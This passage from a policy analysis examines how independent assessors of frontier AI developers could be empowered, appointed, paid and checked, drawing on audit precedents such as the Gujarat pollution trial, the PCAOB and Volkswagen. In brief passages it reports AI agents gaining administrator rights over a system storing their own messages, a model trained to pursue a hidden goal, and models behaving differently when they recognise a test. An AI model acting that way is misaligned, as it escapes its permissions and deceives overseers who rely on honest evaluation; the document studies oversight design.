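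Marking a developer down for withholding records works best before a licence is granted, because the developer needs a decision on its application. It works less well once the model is in use or where only a grant is at stake. A company that expects its records to reveal something terrible may prefer a bad mark for secrecy to handing them over. A licensing law could therefore add powers to compel access, and a contract or grant could include many of these powers as terms.

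The most basic power is entry. METR went back to OpenAI because OpenAI invited it, and a company with more to hide might not have. A right to enter at short notice would let an assessor see how staff work on an ordinary day. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 1978 that workplace inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses entry, though it has given inspectors more freedom in closely regulated trades such as mining and gun dealing. Legislators could make consent to inspection a condition of the licence, but they should expect a court challenge.

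Assessors can examine only the records that survive. OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator rights on the system that stored them. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents deleted much but could not rule it out. A legal duty to preserve evidence could begin automatically with any serious incident and cover logs, messages and the model itself. Under such a duty, OpenAI would have to keep an intact copy of the research model it shut down, so that assessors could later run it in a sealed environment.

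An assessor also needs the power to choose whom it interviews. The people a company approves for interviews may be honest and helpful but not know what went wrong. If the law compels employees to answer, it has to protect them from incriminating themselves and let them bring a lawyer. It should also let them speak without a manager in the room.

Some of the most useful information will come from people whom assessors did not think to question. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, one of the two reports that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who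 report dangers to officials or within the company. A licensing law could extend this protection to reports to a licensed assessor, so that employees would not have to guess whether they could be fired for talking to one.

Retesting would have settled the question about GPT-5.5. After a developer repairs a fault, the assessor should be able to test the version that customers will receive, and no licence should be granted until the results are in. Otherwise, the developer could announce a repair and start selling the model before the assessor had checked it.

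Assessors need one last power, which is to publish. If an assessor cannot publish anything about internal models, the public learns nothing about some of the most capable systems. A state scheme could give assessors the right to publish their conclusions and let an official decide what is redacted. Illinois, by contrast, leaves redactions largely to the company.

Officials who wanted to punish a developer could overwhelm it with demands for documents or send inspectors every week. Written reasons, deadlines and a quick appeal to a judge would help prevent this. Another option is to reserve the most intrusive powers for serious incidents. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* made a similar suggestion, that investigation be compulsory above a set level of severity.

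### Secrets, stolen weights and dangerous findings

Developers have good reasons to worry about access this deep. A training method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to discover might be explained in a single conversation. The risk grows when the same few evaluators work for competing companies, as METR does for OpenAI and Anthropic. An evaluator could accidentally reveal something by asking one company a question prompted by what it learned at the other.

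Before a merger, companies let a small "clean team" study a rival's confidential information in a closed environment and keep the team's members out of business decisions. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI. They also suggest having auditors work on the company's premises, making them contractually liable for leaks, and splitting an audit so that no one person sees everything. An AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share directly, they add, though METR's experience with AI analysts is a reason for caution. Using a separate team for each developer would reduce leaks between rivals, but the field has few experts to divide among those teams.

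In October METR said that people studying unreleased models should ideally have the same access as an employee working on similar questions, including access to the training code. Without that access, an assessor can record that a model deceives people but may struggle to find out why. Trade secrecy is a reason to control how assessors see such material, but a much weaker reason to withhold it entirely, since the company already trusts many of its own employees with it.

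Stolen weights would be more dangerous than a leaked training method, but assessors rarely need their own copy of the weights. They can use the developer's computers to run tests, examine the network's activity and even retrain the model. A regulator that insisted on keeping copies of every model would give thieves a second target, possibly one that is easier to steal from. The law should therefore give assessors the right to use the weights, but generally not the right to take a copy.

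When assessors work on the company's machines, the company may be able to see their private tests and could then train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments in which the auditor cannot take the model and the company cannot see the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, though only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Until such environments can handle a frontier model, assessors could keep their most important tests on their own equipment and send questions to the model from outside.

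A report can be dangerous if it explains how to defeat a safeguard or get a model to help with a weapon. The assessor can tell the company and the regulator immediately, publish the conclusion, and withhold the method until the company has fixed the fault. Some methods should probably never be published. This exception to publication is narrow, and a company may try to stretch it to cover findings that are merely embarrassing. METR's agreement with Anthropic limits this by fixing in advance the categories of information that can be redacted and by letting METR criticise redactions in public.

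In a licensing scheme, the regulator should receive the full report, so that redactions never hide facts from it. Someone independent would still have to rule on what the public may read, and would need a deadline. Otherwise a company could keep disputing passages until its model had been on sale for months.

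## Who appoints, pays and checks the assessors

An assessor with full access rights may still be lenient if the company it examines chose it, pays it and can replace it next year. Listed companies have long hired their own financial auditors, and the AI schemes of 2026 mostly copy this arrangement, known as auditee pays. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act forbid fees that depend on the result, but the developer still hires its yearly auditor. OpenAI selected the four organisations it admitted in November, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it also counts their work towards its promises under the White House Accord. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies selected. This overlooks the government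 institutes but is nearly true of all other assessors.

### How a licence sharpens the conflict

A company can influence assessors who live on its repeat contracts, own its shares, or later take a job there, as *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out. Even an unpaid assessor can depend on a developer's goodwill. METR took no fee for its investigation at OpenAI, but METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that the work continues (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026).

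When an assessment is voluntary, the company has some reason to want a strict assessor, because an easy pass will not impress sceptical customers. A licence is worth the same whichever assessor recommended it, so a company seeking one wants the assessor most likely to say yes. The market leader in the earlier example loses about $2.7 million for each day that a new model is late, while a moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million or more. A single day's delay could cost more than the audit, so the company would care far more about the likely verdict than the fee. The assessor has perhaps five possible clients. If it loses one for being strict, it loses a fifth of its market, and the other four will hear that it was strict.

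More competition among assessors could make them more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where drivers choose the garage. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at a higher rate, and drivers tended not to return to a garage that had failed their car.

People draw opposite lessons from the best-known failure, Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work, and it approved accounts that hid large debts. Koivula and Tlaie conclude that financial dependence undermines oversight. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported California's auditor laws, points out in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that the scandal destroyed Andersen, so an auditor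 that approves false accounts risks its own collapse. Both are right, but the need to protect its reputation didn't stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company appoints and pays the auditor comes from a study of factory pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Under the state's existing rules, certain factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their air and water pollution every year, and each factory chose and paid its own. Gujarat already had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. It certified auditors, capped the number of factories each could take on,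 and limited how many years in a row an auditor could serve the same factory.

These safeguards had largely failed. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings also bunched just below the limit.

The trial covered 473 factories in and around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers drew about half of them at random to have their audits under new rules:

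1. The factory no longer chose its auditor, who was assigned at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to pay for proper measurements.
3. Independent engineers measured again at a random sample of the factories, so that the regulator could compare their readings with the auditors'.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate by this comparison.

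Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new ones, which suggests that the old rules were the problem, not just a few dishonest firms.

Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because Gujarat's regulator could close a factory and kept its harshest penalties for extreme cases.

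*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a separate experiment over the same period, in which the four researchers doubled how often the regulator's own staff inspected some factories. Compliance rose only slightly. The staff had already been choosing to visit the worst polluters, and most of the extra visits went to factories whose violations were too small to punish. So checking more often may achieve little if the extra checks don't find anything the regulator would act on.

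The audit trial's main limit is that it tested the new rules as a package, so its results cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements.

### What AI could copy from Gujarat

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. A legislature could charge each developer a fee and have a public office pay the assessors, however many developers there are.

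Random assignment would work in a reduced form. If there were six competent assessors and two had a conflict of interest with a particular developer, the regulator could draw lots among the other four. The assessor chosen would need to stay for perhaps two or three years, because it takes months to learn how a developer's systems work. The draw would stop the developer from rewarding a lenient assessor with another contract, but the developer could still reward the assessor's staff with jobs.

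Repeat checks work much better for model tests than for judgements about whether a safety framework is adequate. A second team can rerun a sample of tests on a saved copy of the model, much as the engineers in Gujarat returned to remeasure the same chimneys. If two assessors disagree about a framework, however, that doesn't show that either was lying, because honest assessors can reach different judgements.

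A regulator could also test assessors on problems it already knows the answers to. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find the problem. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could not examine the model's internals or training data, failed. A regulator could plant faults in the same way, then base part of assessors' pay on the results or stop using those who repeatedly missed the faults. This would make it easy to identify assessors who cannot find planted faults, though those who pass might still miss faults that arise naturally.

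There are too few frontier AI developers to repeat the trial at the same scale. With hundreds of factories, the researchers could separate the effect of the rules from chance. If five developers had fewer serious incidents after a reform, nobody could be confident that the reform was the cause.

### Government bodies, private firms, pooled money and peers

| Arrangement | Independence | Skill | Who pays | Speed |
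|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government body | Needs no developer's custom, but ministers can put pressure on it | Access to secret knowledge of weapons and hacking; struggles to match industry salaries | Taxpayers, or developers through a fee | Slow if short of staff |
| Private assessors registered by the state | Weak if the developer chooses them, better if the state does | Can specialise and pay more | Usually the assessed developer | Fast while assessors are available |
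| Pooled industry fund | No developer pays its own assessor, but the industry finances the fund | The same private assessors | All developers together | A little slower, since the fund has to make the appointment |
| Panel of peers | Members may be rivals, friends or future colleagues | Good at judging practices, less suited to long technical tests | Often the members' employers, through their time | Suited to periodic reviews, not urgent releases |

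In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) makes a good case for government assessors. Her paper, for the Institute for Security and Technology, is a close reading of the framework OpenAI proposed in June. Governments usually rely on accredited private assessors when there is too much work for officials, as the United States does for the many cloud services its agencies buy. Khan argues that with roughly five frontier developers, the government could assess them itself, perhaps sooner and more independently, and with less need to share classified information. She accepts that a mix of government and private assessors might become reasonable as the number of models grows.

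However, evaluation by a public body that is short of staff can become a formality. OpenAI's framework would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed the statutory deadline for any reason, including a lack of people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

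Suppose the deadline is 45 days, an evaluation takes one team 30 days, and CAISI has two teams. If five developers submit models in the same week, the teams finish two evaluations by day 30 and two more by day 60. On day 45, three of the five models can go on sale without a completed evaluation. Developers would also have a reason to lobby against a larger budget for CAISI. Khan proposes either matching the agency's funding to its workload or replacing automatic permission with a limited extension. In this example, a 15-day extension would give the teams time to finish two more evaluations.

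More money would help CAISI only if it could use it to hire specialists. The June House discussion draft implied about $100 million a year, according to Khan, who thinks that pay for scarce experts and secure facilities for classified work will be harder to afford than computing. High-assurance audits of five developers, at $5 million a year each, would use only a quarter of that. But CAISI would also have to write standards, certify assessors, work with other agencies and measure how far AI is speeding up its own development, and the same few specialists would have to do much of this work.

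Government assessors may also favour developers. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of the ministry responsible for science and technology, so both answer to politicians who want the industry to grow. A fixed term for the director and a right to publish findings without a minister's approval would reduce this risk.

A pooled fund would keep assessment in the private sector without letting developers hire their own assessors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated in 2025 at about $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. Even the lower figure should cover the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues expect a high-assurance audit to cost. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them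 after a set period.

The plan would begin with voluntary money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and a developer angered by a bad report might stop contributing. A compulsory charge would prevent that. It would be fairer to base the charge on total spending on computing than on capital spending, because a developer that rents its computers may have much less capital spending than one that builds its own data centres. If developers help to govern the fund, it cannot protect assessors from pressure that the whole industry supports, such as pressure for easier standards.

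Peer panels work fairly well for British universities, where a panel can draw on experts from many institutions and members can step aside when their own university is assessed. With only five developers, nearly every insider works for the assessed company or a direct rival, and a rival's employee on the panel would see valuable trade secrets. American accounting firms used to review one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen, Enron's auditor, a clean review just after Enron went bankrupt.

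America's nuclear operators are a more encouraging case. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an institute that inspects each plant using staff from other plants, and its grades affect what operators pay for insurance. But the operators competed little, and a government regulator backed the institute. AI developers may share the operators' fear that one company's accident will hurt them all, but they compete fiercely. Academics and retired engineers could still serve on panels that review standards or hear appeals.

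For a licence, it would probably be best for a public office to appoint private assessors and pay them from a compulsory charge. Government staff would do the tests that need classified knowledge and repeat a sample of the rest. For a small research grant, an assessor paid by the company might be good enough if there are strict conflict-of-interest rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. This danger is greatest where a lenient report brings a legal benefit.

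### California's register of auditors

California has begun with private assessors hired by the developer. Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must first register with the state. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Tests of what a model can do and audits of purely voluntary promises may therefore fall outside the rules.

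To register, an auditor pays a fee and supplies its contact details, its certifications, a list of the laws it audits under, a short description of its services and an account of its methods. The state publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The main conflict rules are:

- An auditor may not audit a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count by itself.
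- It may not judge its own work, such as a safety process it designed for the company.
- Individuals may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while they are taking part in the audit.
- People who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit may not work on it until 12 months after leaving that job.

Earlier versions of the bill would have barred an auditor from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law lets an individual auditor take a job at the company within days of finishing the audit. Accountants and accounting firms can satisfy the rules on independence and report contents by following their own profession's standards.

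Under AB 1405, the auditor's report must cover the audit's scope, results, limitations and any gaps in access, and suggest how to correct faults where appropriate. The auditor must keep the report and the evidence behind it for at least ten years, so investigators could find out after an accident what the auditor had seen. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company. The state can investigate after someone reports misconduct, and can remove an auditor from its register after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem. The auditor may not stop its employees from reporting violations or punish them for doing so. Employees' reports matter because the law does not require routine inspections, and a company will not complain about an undeservedly good report.

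Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of the bill. She argued that a registry without clear standards would create distrust, according to Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing. The final law tells auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Few are available for frontier AI, so her objection still has some merit.

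The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moves the deadline for opening the register, setting the fees and creating a way to report misconduct from 1 January 2029, the date set by AB 1405, to 1 December 2027. Mondaq also gives 1 May 2027 for the register, but that is the order's deadline for the SB 813 criteria. The order does not change the date of the ban, so for 13 months California could have a working register while unregistered auditors continued to sell covered audits legally.

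The recommendations that followed in November would go well beyond registration. The state would license auditors, revoke the licences of those that were not independent or expert enough, and consider assigning auditors to companies itself, according to Jefferson Public Radio. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed verifiers would have to give regulators their unredacted findings. State assignment would bring California close to the Gujarat rules, though California would also need central payment and repeat checks to match them. The recommended surcharge on the fees that companies pay to auditors is unhelpful. It would help to fund public computing, but it would widen the price gap between a thorough audit and a superficial one.

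### Who audits the auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee financial auditors, in response to Enron and other scandals. The PCAOB registers the firms that audit companies listed in America, sets their standards, inspects their work, and can fine or bar them. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and most others at least every three years. A charge on the listed companies provides most of its money, so it does not depend on payments that an audit firm could withhold.

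PCAOB inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, often the riskiest, and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB publishes the faults its inspectors find in these audits, without naming the client. It keeps criticism of the firm's general quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

Inspectors still find many faults. In 2023 they judged that auditors had lacked enough evidence in 46% of the audits they examined, and in 2024 in 39%. These percentages exaggerate the problem across all audits, since inspectors look for trouble, and they do not show whether audits would have been worse without inspection. Researchers have found better comparisons:

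- Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with others whose governments kept inspectors out. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls.
- Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) used the fact that inspections began at different times for different auditors. Investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news after its auditor entered the system, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.
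- DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the reforms, and that they had been of lower quality than those that stayed.
- Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that companies did not seem to treat the PCAOB's reports as a guide to an auditor's quality, and noted that the reports revealed less than the old peer reviews had.

Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that inspection improves audits, although they cannot show how many frauds auditors still miss. The evidence for publishing vague reports is much weaker.

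An AI equivalent would be small. If five developers each have one major audit a year, inspectors could examine all five instead of a sample. They could read the auditor's notes, repeat a few tests, and ask why any worrying result was left out of the final report. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department power to license and discipline the organisations that verify very large developers. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition.

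Disqualifying a bad assessor will be difficult if there are only a few good ones. Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms. When federal prosecutors found in 2005 that one of them, KPMG, had helped clients evade taxes, they agreed not to try the firm if it paid $456 million and changed its conduct, partly because a conviction might have destroyed it. A regulator of AI assessors would need milder penalties, such as fines, a ban on new clients, or the removal of particular individuals.

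### A few experts with many employers

The shortage of qualified assessors affects every arrangement. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors cannot check a role they do not understand. He wants an audit team to mirror the developer's team, with an expert for every role. Such a team would have to include people who have trained frontier models, and very few of them work outside frontier developers.

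Many assessors have therefore worked for the companies they assess. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, came from OpenAI. So did Paul Christiano, who became head of safety at CAISI's forerunner in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK institute, previously worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They are useful largely because of this experience. Khan considers such moves almost unavoidable, and for that reason supports rules on recusal, separating conflicted staff and waiting periods before job changes.

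Former employees may also own shares that they cannot sell for some time, as Koivula and Tlaie point out. An assessor whose savings depend on the developer's value has a direct interest in a good result. The simplest rule is to keep such people off assessments of that company until they have sold their shares, and to let them assess its rivals only if a harsh report would not raise the value of those shares. The second condition will exclude many of them, because in a market of five companies, customers of a developer that loses its licence will often move to a competitor.

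Movement in the other direction, from inspector to inspected firm, can be just as damaging. In 2015 KPMG hired a PCAOB inspector, who brought confidential lists of audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Other PCAOB staff later leaked more. KPMG staff used the information to review and correct their files before inspectors arrived, and in 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle charges over this and cheating in internal training exams. An AI assessor who moved to a developer could bring the private tests that the developer's next model would have to pass, which would be more useful than a list of planned inspections.

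A one-year wait before joining an assessed developer would make an assessor's knowledge of the tests less valuable, because many of the tests would have changed. It would also discourage good people from becoming assessors if the year were unpaid. The public office that appoints assessors could pay them for part of the year, or let them work in universities or for other public bodies. It could also fund training for engineers who have never worked for a frontier developer but already know how to attack a system and write up what they found, such as those in computer security.

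## How assessed developers would respond

A skilled and independent assessor makes AI safer only if developers respond by fixing faults. For a developer that cares about nothing but money, complying pays when

p × q × S > C,

where p is the chance that the assessor finds a failure, q is the chance that the government then imposes the consequence, S is the size of the consequence, and C is the cost of complying.

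### A huge threat and a modest fine

As an example with invented figures, suppose a safeguard costs $40 million, mostly because it delays a new model by about two weeks, and assessors catch half of the developers that leave it out. One government threatens to withdraw the licences of those caught but almost never does, while another fines them nearly every time.

| | Loss of licence | Fine |
|---|---|---|
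| Size of the consequence | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Chance that the assessor finds the failure | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the government then acts | 0.5% | 90% |
| Average loss from leaving out the safeguard | $25 million | $45 million |

The fine is a hundredth of what the developer would lose with its licence, but only the fine makes the safeguard worth its price. This result depends on how likely the first government is to withdraw the licence, which nobody knows. If it did so in one case in 100 instead of one in 200, the average loss would be $50 million and the threat of withdrawal would be a stronger incentive than the fine. No frontier developer has ever lost such a licence, so executives would have to guess the probability, and confident executives would guess a low one.

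The fine also stops working if assessors catch fewer than about 44% of failures, so a regulator that gives them too little access and independence may need much larger penalties.

Mistaken findings weaken the incentive too. The inequality assumes that a developer with the safeguard always passes. If its chance of failing is instead 14%, as it was for a sound company in the earlier example with three minimum scores, the safeguard lowers that chance from 50% to 14%. This saves the developer about $32 million in fines on average, which is less than the safeguard costs.

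The people who make the decision may also escape its consequences. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch date might work elsewhere by the time the company is fined. Anthropic's framework would have each developer name the officer mainly accountable for its safety framework. This helps a little, but the company would still pay the penalty.

### Threats that developers may not believe

Closing a leading developer would hurt many people who had done nothing wrong. Government departments would lose software they use daily, businesses would have to rebuild their products on another model, and investors would lose money. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, according to Internazionale's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), and a share sale would spread those losses to many ordinary savers. OpenAI has also proposed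 that the government take a 5% stake in the company, a plan discussed in CSIS's *Illinois Mandates Third-Party Audits of Frontier Labs*. If we assume the company is worth $1 trillion, a suspension that cut its value by a fifth would cost the government $10 billion.

The controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that the US government will sometimes restrict a leading developer. But without a published standard, such a penalty may fall on developers regardless of how careful they are, which gives them no reason to be careful.

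A smaller penalty is more credible because officials can impose it without much harm to themselves or the public. One option is to freeze new releases until the developer fixes the fault, while customers keep the models they already have. If delay costs the market leader $2.7 million a day, as in the earlier example, a 37-day freeze would cost it about as much as the $100 million fine. The cost grows until the developer fixes the fault, so officials don't have to work out the right amount in advance.

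Making the consequence automatic raises q further. If a statute stops new releases whenever an audit is 30 days late, a minister who wants to help the company has to do so openly, by changing the law or granting a published exemption. Automatic rules suit facts that are easy to establish, such as a missing report, but work poorly for disputed judgements about whether safeguards are adequate.

There is decent evidence that companies notice whether a regulator acts. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Mills that had not been fined improved almost as much as the one that had. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. Frontier developers are few and watch one another closely, so if one were fined, the others would almost certainly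 notice.

Small fines can fail because people may treat them as a price. When day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000). A rich developer might likewise pay $100 million and carry on. Penalties therefore need to rise with each repeated failure, and the regulator needs the power to suspend the licence of a developer that keeps paying instead of complying. The threat of suspension is also more believable after repeated fines, because officials can point to failures that the company chose not to fix.

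### Rewarding the work that assessors can measure

A developer does many kinds of safety work, which the inequality treats as a single thing that the developer either pays for or doesn't. Assessors can measure some kinds much better than others. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) analysed this problem for employers. If an employer pays generously for a task it can measure, workers take time away from tasks it can't, and a flat wage may produce better work overall. In one of their examples, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores might neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

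A hypothetical developer has 100 safety staff. Some test whether its models would help people make weapons, which an assessor can measure fairly well. The others watch what the models do inside the company, which the assessor can barely see. If the protection in each area equals the square root of the number of staff, each extra person adds less than the last, and a company that values both areas equally puts 50 people in each.

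A condition on a licence now doubles what protection in the tested area is worth to the company. With a people in the tested area and b in the other, the company maximises

2√a + √b, where a + b = 100.

The best split is 80 for the tested area and 20 for the untested area. Protection rises by 26% in the tested area and falls by 37% in the untested area. If the public values both equally, it is about 5% worse off, although the assessor would report a large improvement.

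This result assumes that the company only reassigns existing staff. If it kept the same split but hired 12 more people, the public would be slightly better off. Some safety work also helps with other safety work. For instance, logs kept for an assessor help the company's own staff notice a misbehaving model. Whether a condition does harm therefore depends on how much new effort it brings in and how much it diverts, and nobody has measured either for frontier AI.

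The assessor could choose at random which area to examine, after the company had assigned its staff. In this example, both areas would then be worth the same to the company, and it would go back to splitting its staff 50 and 50. But the assessor would have to be able to measure both areas. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures where necessary, instead of merely confirming results on measures the company chose. That would at least stop the company from deciding what is measured.

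### Cheaper ways to pass

Moving staff to a tested area is legal and may do some good. A developer can also improve its chances without making anything safer.

The easiest way for developers to pass an audit may be to promise less, at least where audits check companies against their own standards. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says the Illinois audits will do this. Developers would probably remove numbers and deadlines from their safety frameworks first, because auditors can check those most easily. Researchers could test this prediction by comparing frameworks from before and after the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

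Developers could also exploit the timing of assessments. British academics hurried papers out before research assessment deadlines, and an AI developer has more control over its calendar. In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI asks for clear thresholds above which a new version of a model needs another evaluation. If the threshold were a 10% improvement in some ability, a developer could release three updates of 9% each and improve the model by about 30% without triggering an evaluation. Comparing each version with the last one that assessors examined, rather than the last one released, would prevent this.

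Destroying records that an assessor has asked for may be a crime, but a company can avoid creating them. Lawyers might tell engineers to raise concerns by phone, or route a critical internal review through the legal department so that the company can claim privilege. This also makes the company less safe, because its own managers may never see the warnings.

A discount for honesty can help. Suppose a developer discovers after a release that the $40 million safeguard is missing, and any developer that reports or is caught must install it:

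- If it hides the fault, it has a 50% chance of having to install the safeguard and, most likely, pay the $100 million fine. The average cost is $65 million.
- If it reports the fault and pays a reduced fine of $20 million, the total cost is $60 million.
- If it had installed the safeguard at the start, it would have paid $40 million.

A developer pays less if it reports a missing safeguard than if it hides the omission, and least if it does the work properly. Without the duty to install the safeguard, a developer could leave it out, report the omission, and save $20 million. Under a similar policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can waive the punitive part of a fine for a company that discovers a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it.

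Developers will also look for lenient assessors. Anthropic's framework calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. Highly rated evaluators could then be assigned to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Random assignment was one of the reforms in the Gujarat trial. Ratings might help too, provided that agencies judge evaluators on their reasoning and not on how often they fail companies, since that would reward harshness.

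Lobbying could be a developer's best investment, because a weaker standard makes every later assessment easier to pass. If a weaker standard saved a developer $40 million on each of five models, the developer could spend up to $200 million on lobbying without losing money. Political campaigns cost much less than that. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against state AI rules, has pledged $5 million in Florida's race for governor. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman's money is his own, not OpenAI's. AI News reports that California lawmakers removed compulsory outside audits from SB 53 in September 2025, after technology companies had argued that they were too burdensome.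 This sequence does not prove that the lobbying caused the change.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test. According to the EPA's 2015 notice of violation, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

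Official laboratory tests missed Volkswagen's cheating for years because they followed a known routine. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by putting portable instruments in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. After they published their results in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for an update that didn't solve the problem.

Volkswagen admitted cheating on emissions tests only after the EPA and California's air regulator made it clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models until it explained the readings. The threat was believable because it affected only new diesel cars. Existing owners could keep driving, and Volkswagen could keep selling petrol cars. A freeze on new AI models would be believable for the same reason, since people could keep using existing models.

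The case also shows the limits of fines. In 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled similar allegations for about $83 million in penalties, then a record for an environmental case. Volkswagen evidently thought it would not be caught, or that it could afford to be. It later paid more than $30 billion worldwide in fines, repairs and compensation.

AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Assessors should therefore vary their tests, keep some secret, and compare the results with records of ordinary use. The researchers in West Virginia made a similar comparison when they tested the cars outside the laboratory.

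### Reasons to welcome an assessment

A careful developer may want to be assessed even if the government imposes no penalty for declining. Customers, investors and insurers cannot check its safeguards themselves, and some will pay more or charge less after reading a report they trust. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, makes a version of this argument about countries in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writing that technical leadership will matter little if people and governments do not trust AI enough to adopt it.

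Insurers could have particular influence because they pay when something goes wrong. Some have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide those requests quickly and to buy only from frontier developers with explicit cover for AI risks. An insurer offering this cover would have a strong reason to ask for an audit first.

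Selling shares to the public could give a developer reasons both to welcome outside assessment and to resist it. American law makes companies disclose important risks to investors, who can sue over misleading statements, so directors may want an outsider to confirm the company's safety claims. But shareholders expect revenue to grow, which makes it harder to delay a release.

Private trust works best when the customer would suffer the harm. A bank that buys a coding assistant cares whether the software is reliable and keeps the bank's data secure. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards against someone else using the model to start an epidemic. Governments have to supply most of the incentive to prevent harms of this kind.

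A compulsory assessment can also protect careful developers from careless ones. If one developer installs the $40 million safeguard and its rival does not, the rival releases its model two weeks earlier and may take some of the first developer's customers. Both might prefer a rule that required them both to install it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom" on safety. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, so companies cannot simply agree among themselves to slow down.

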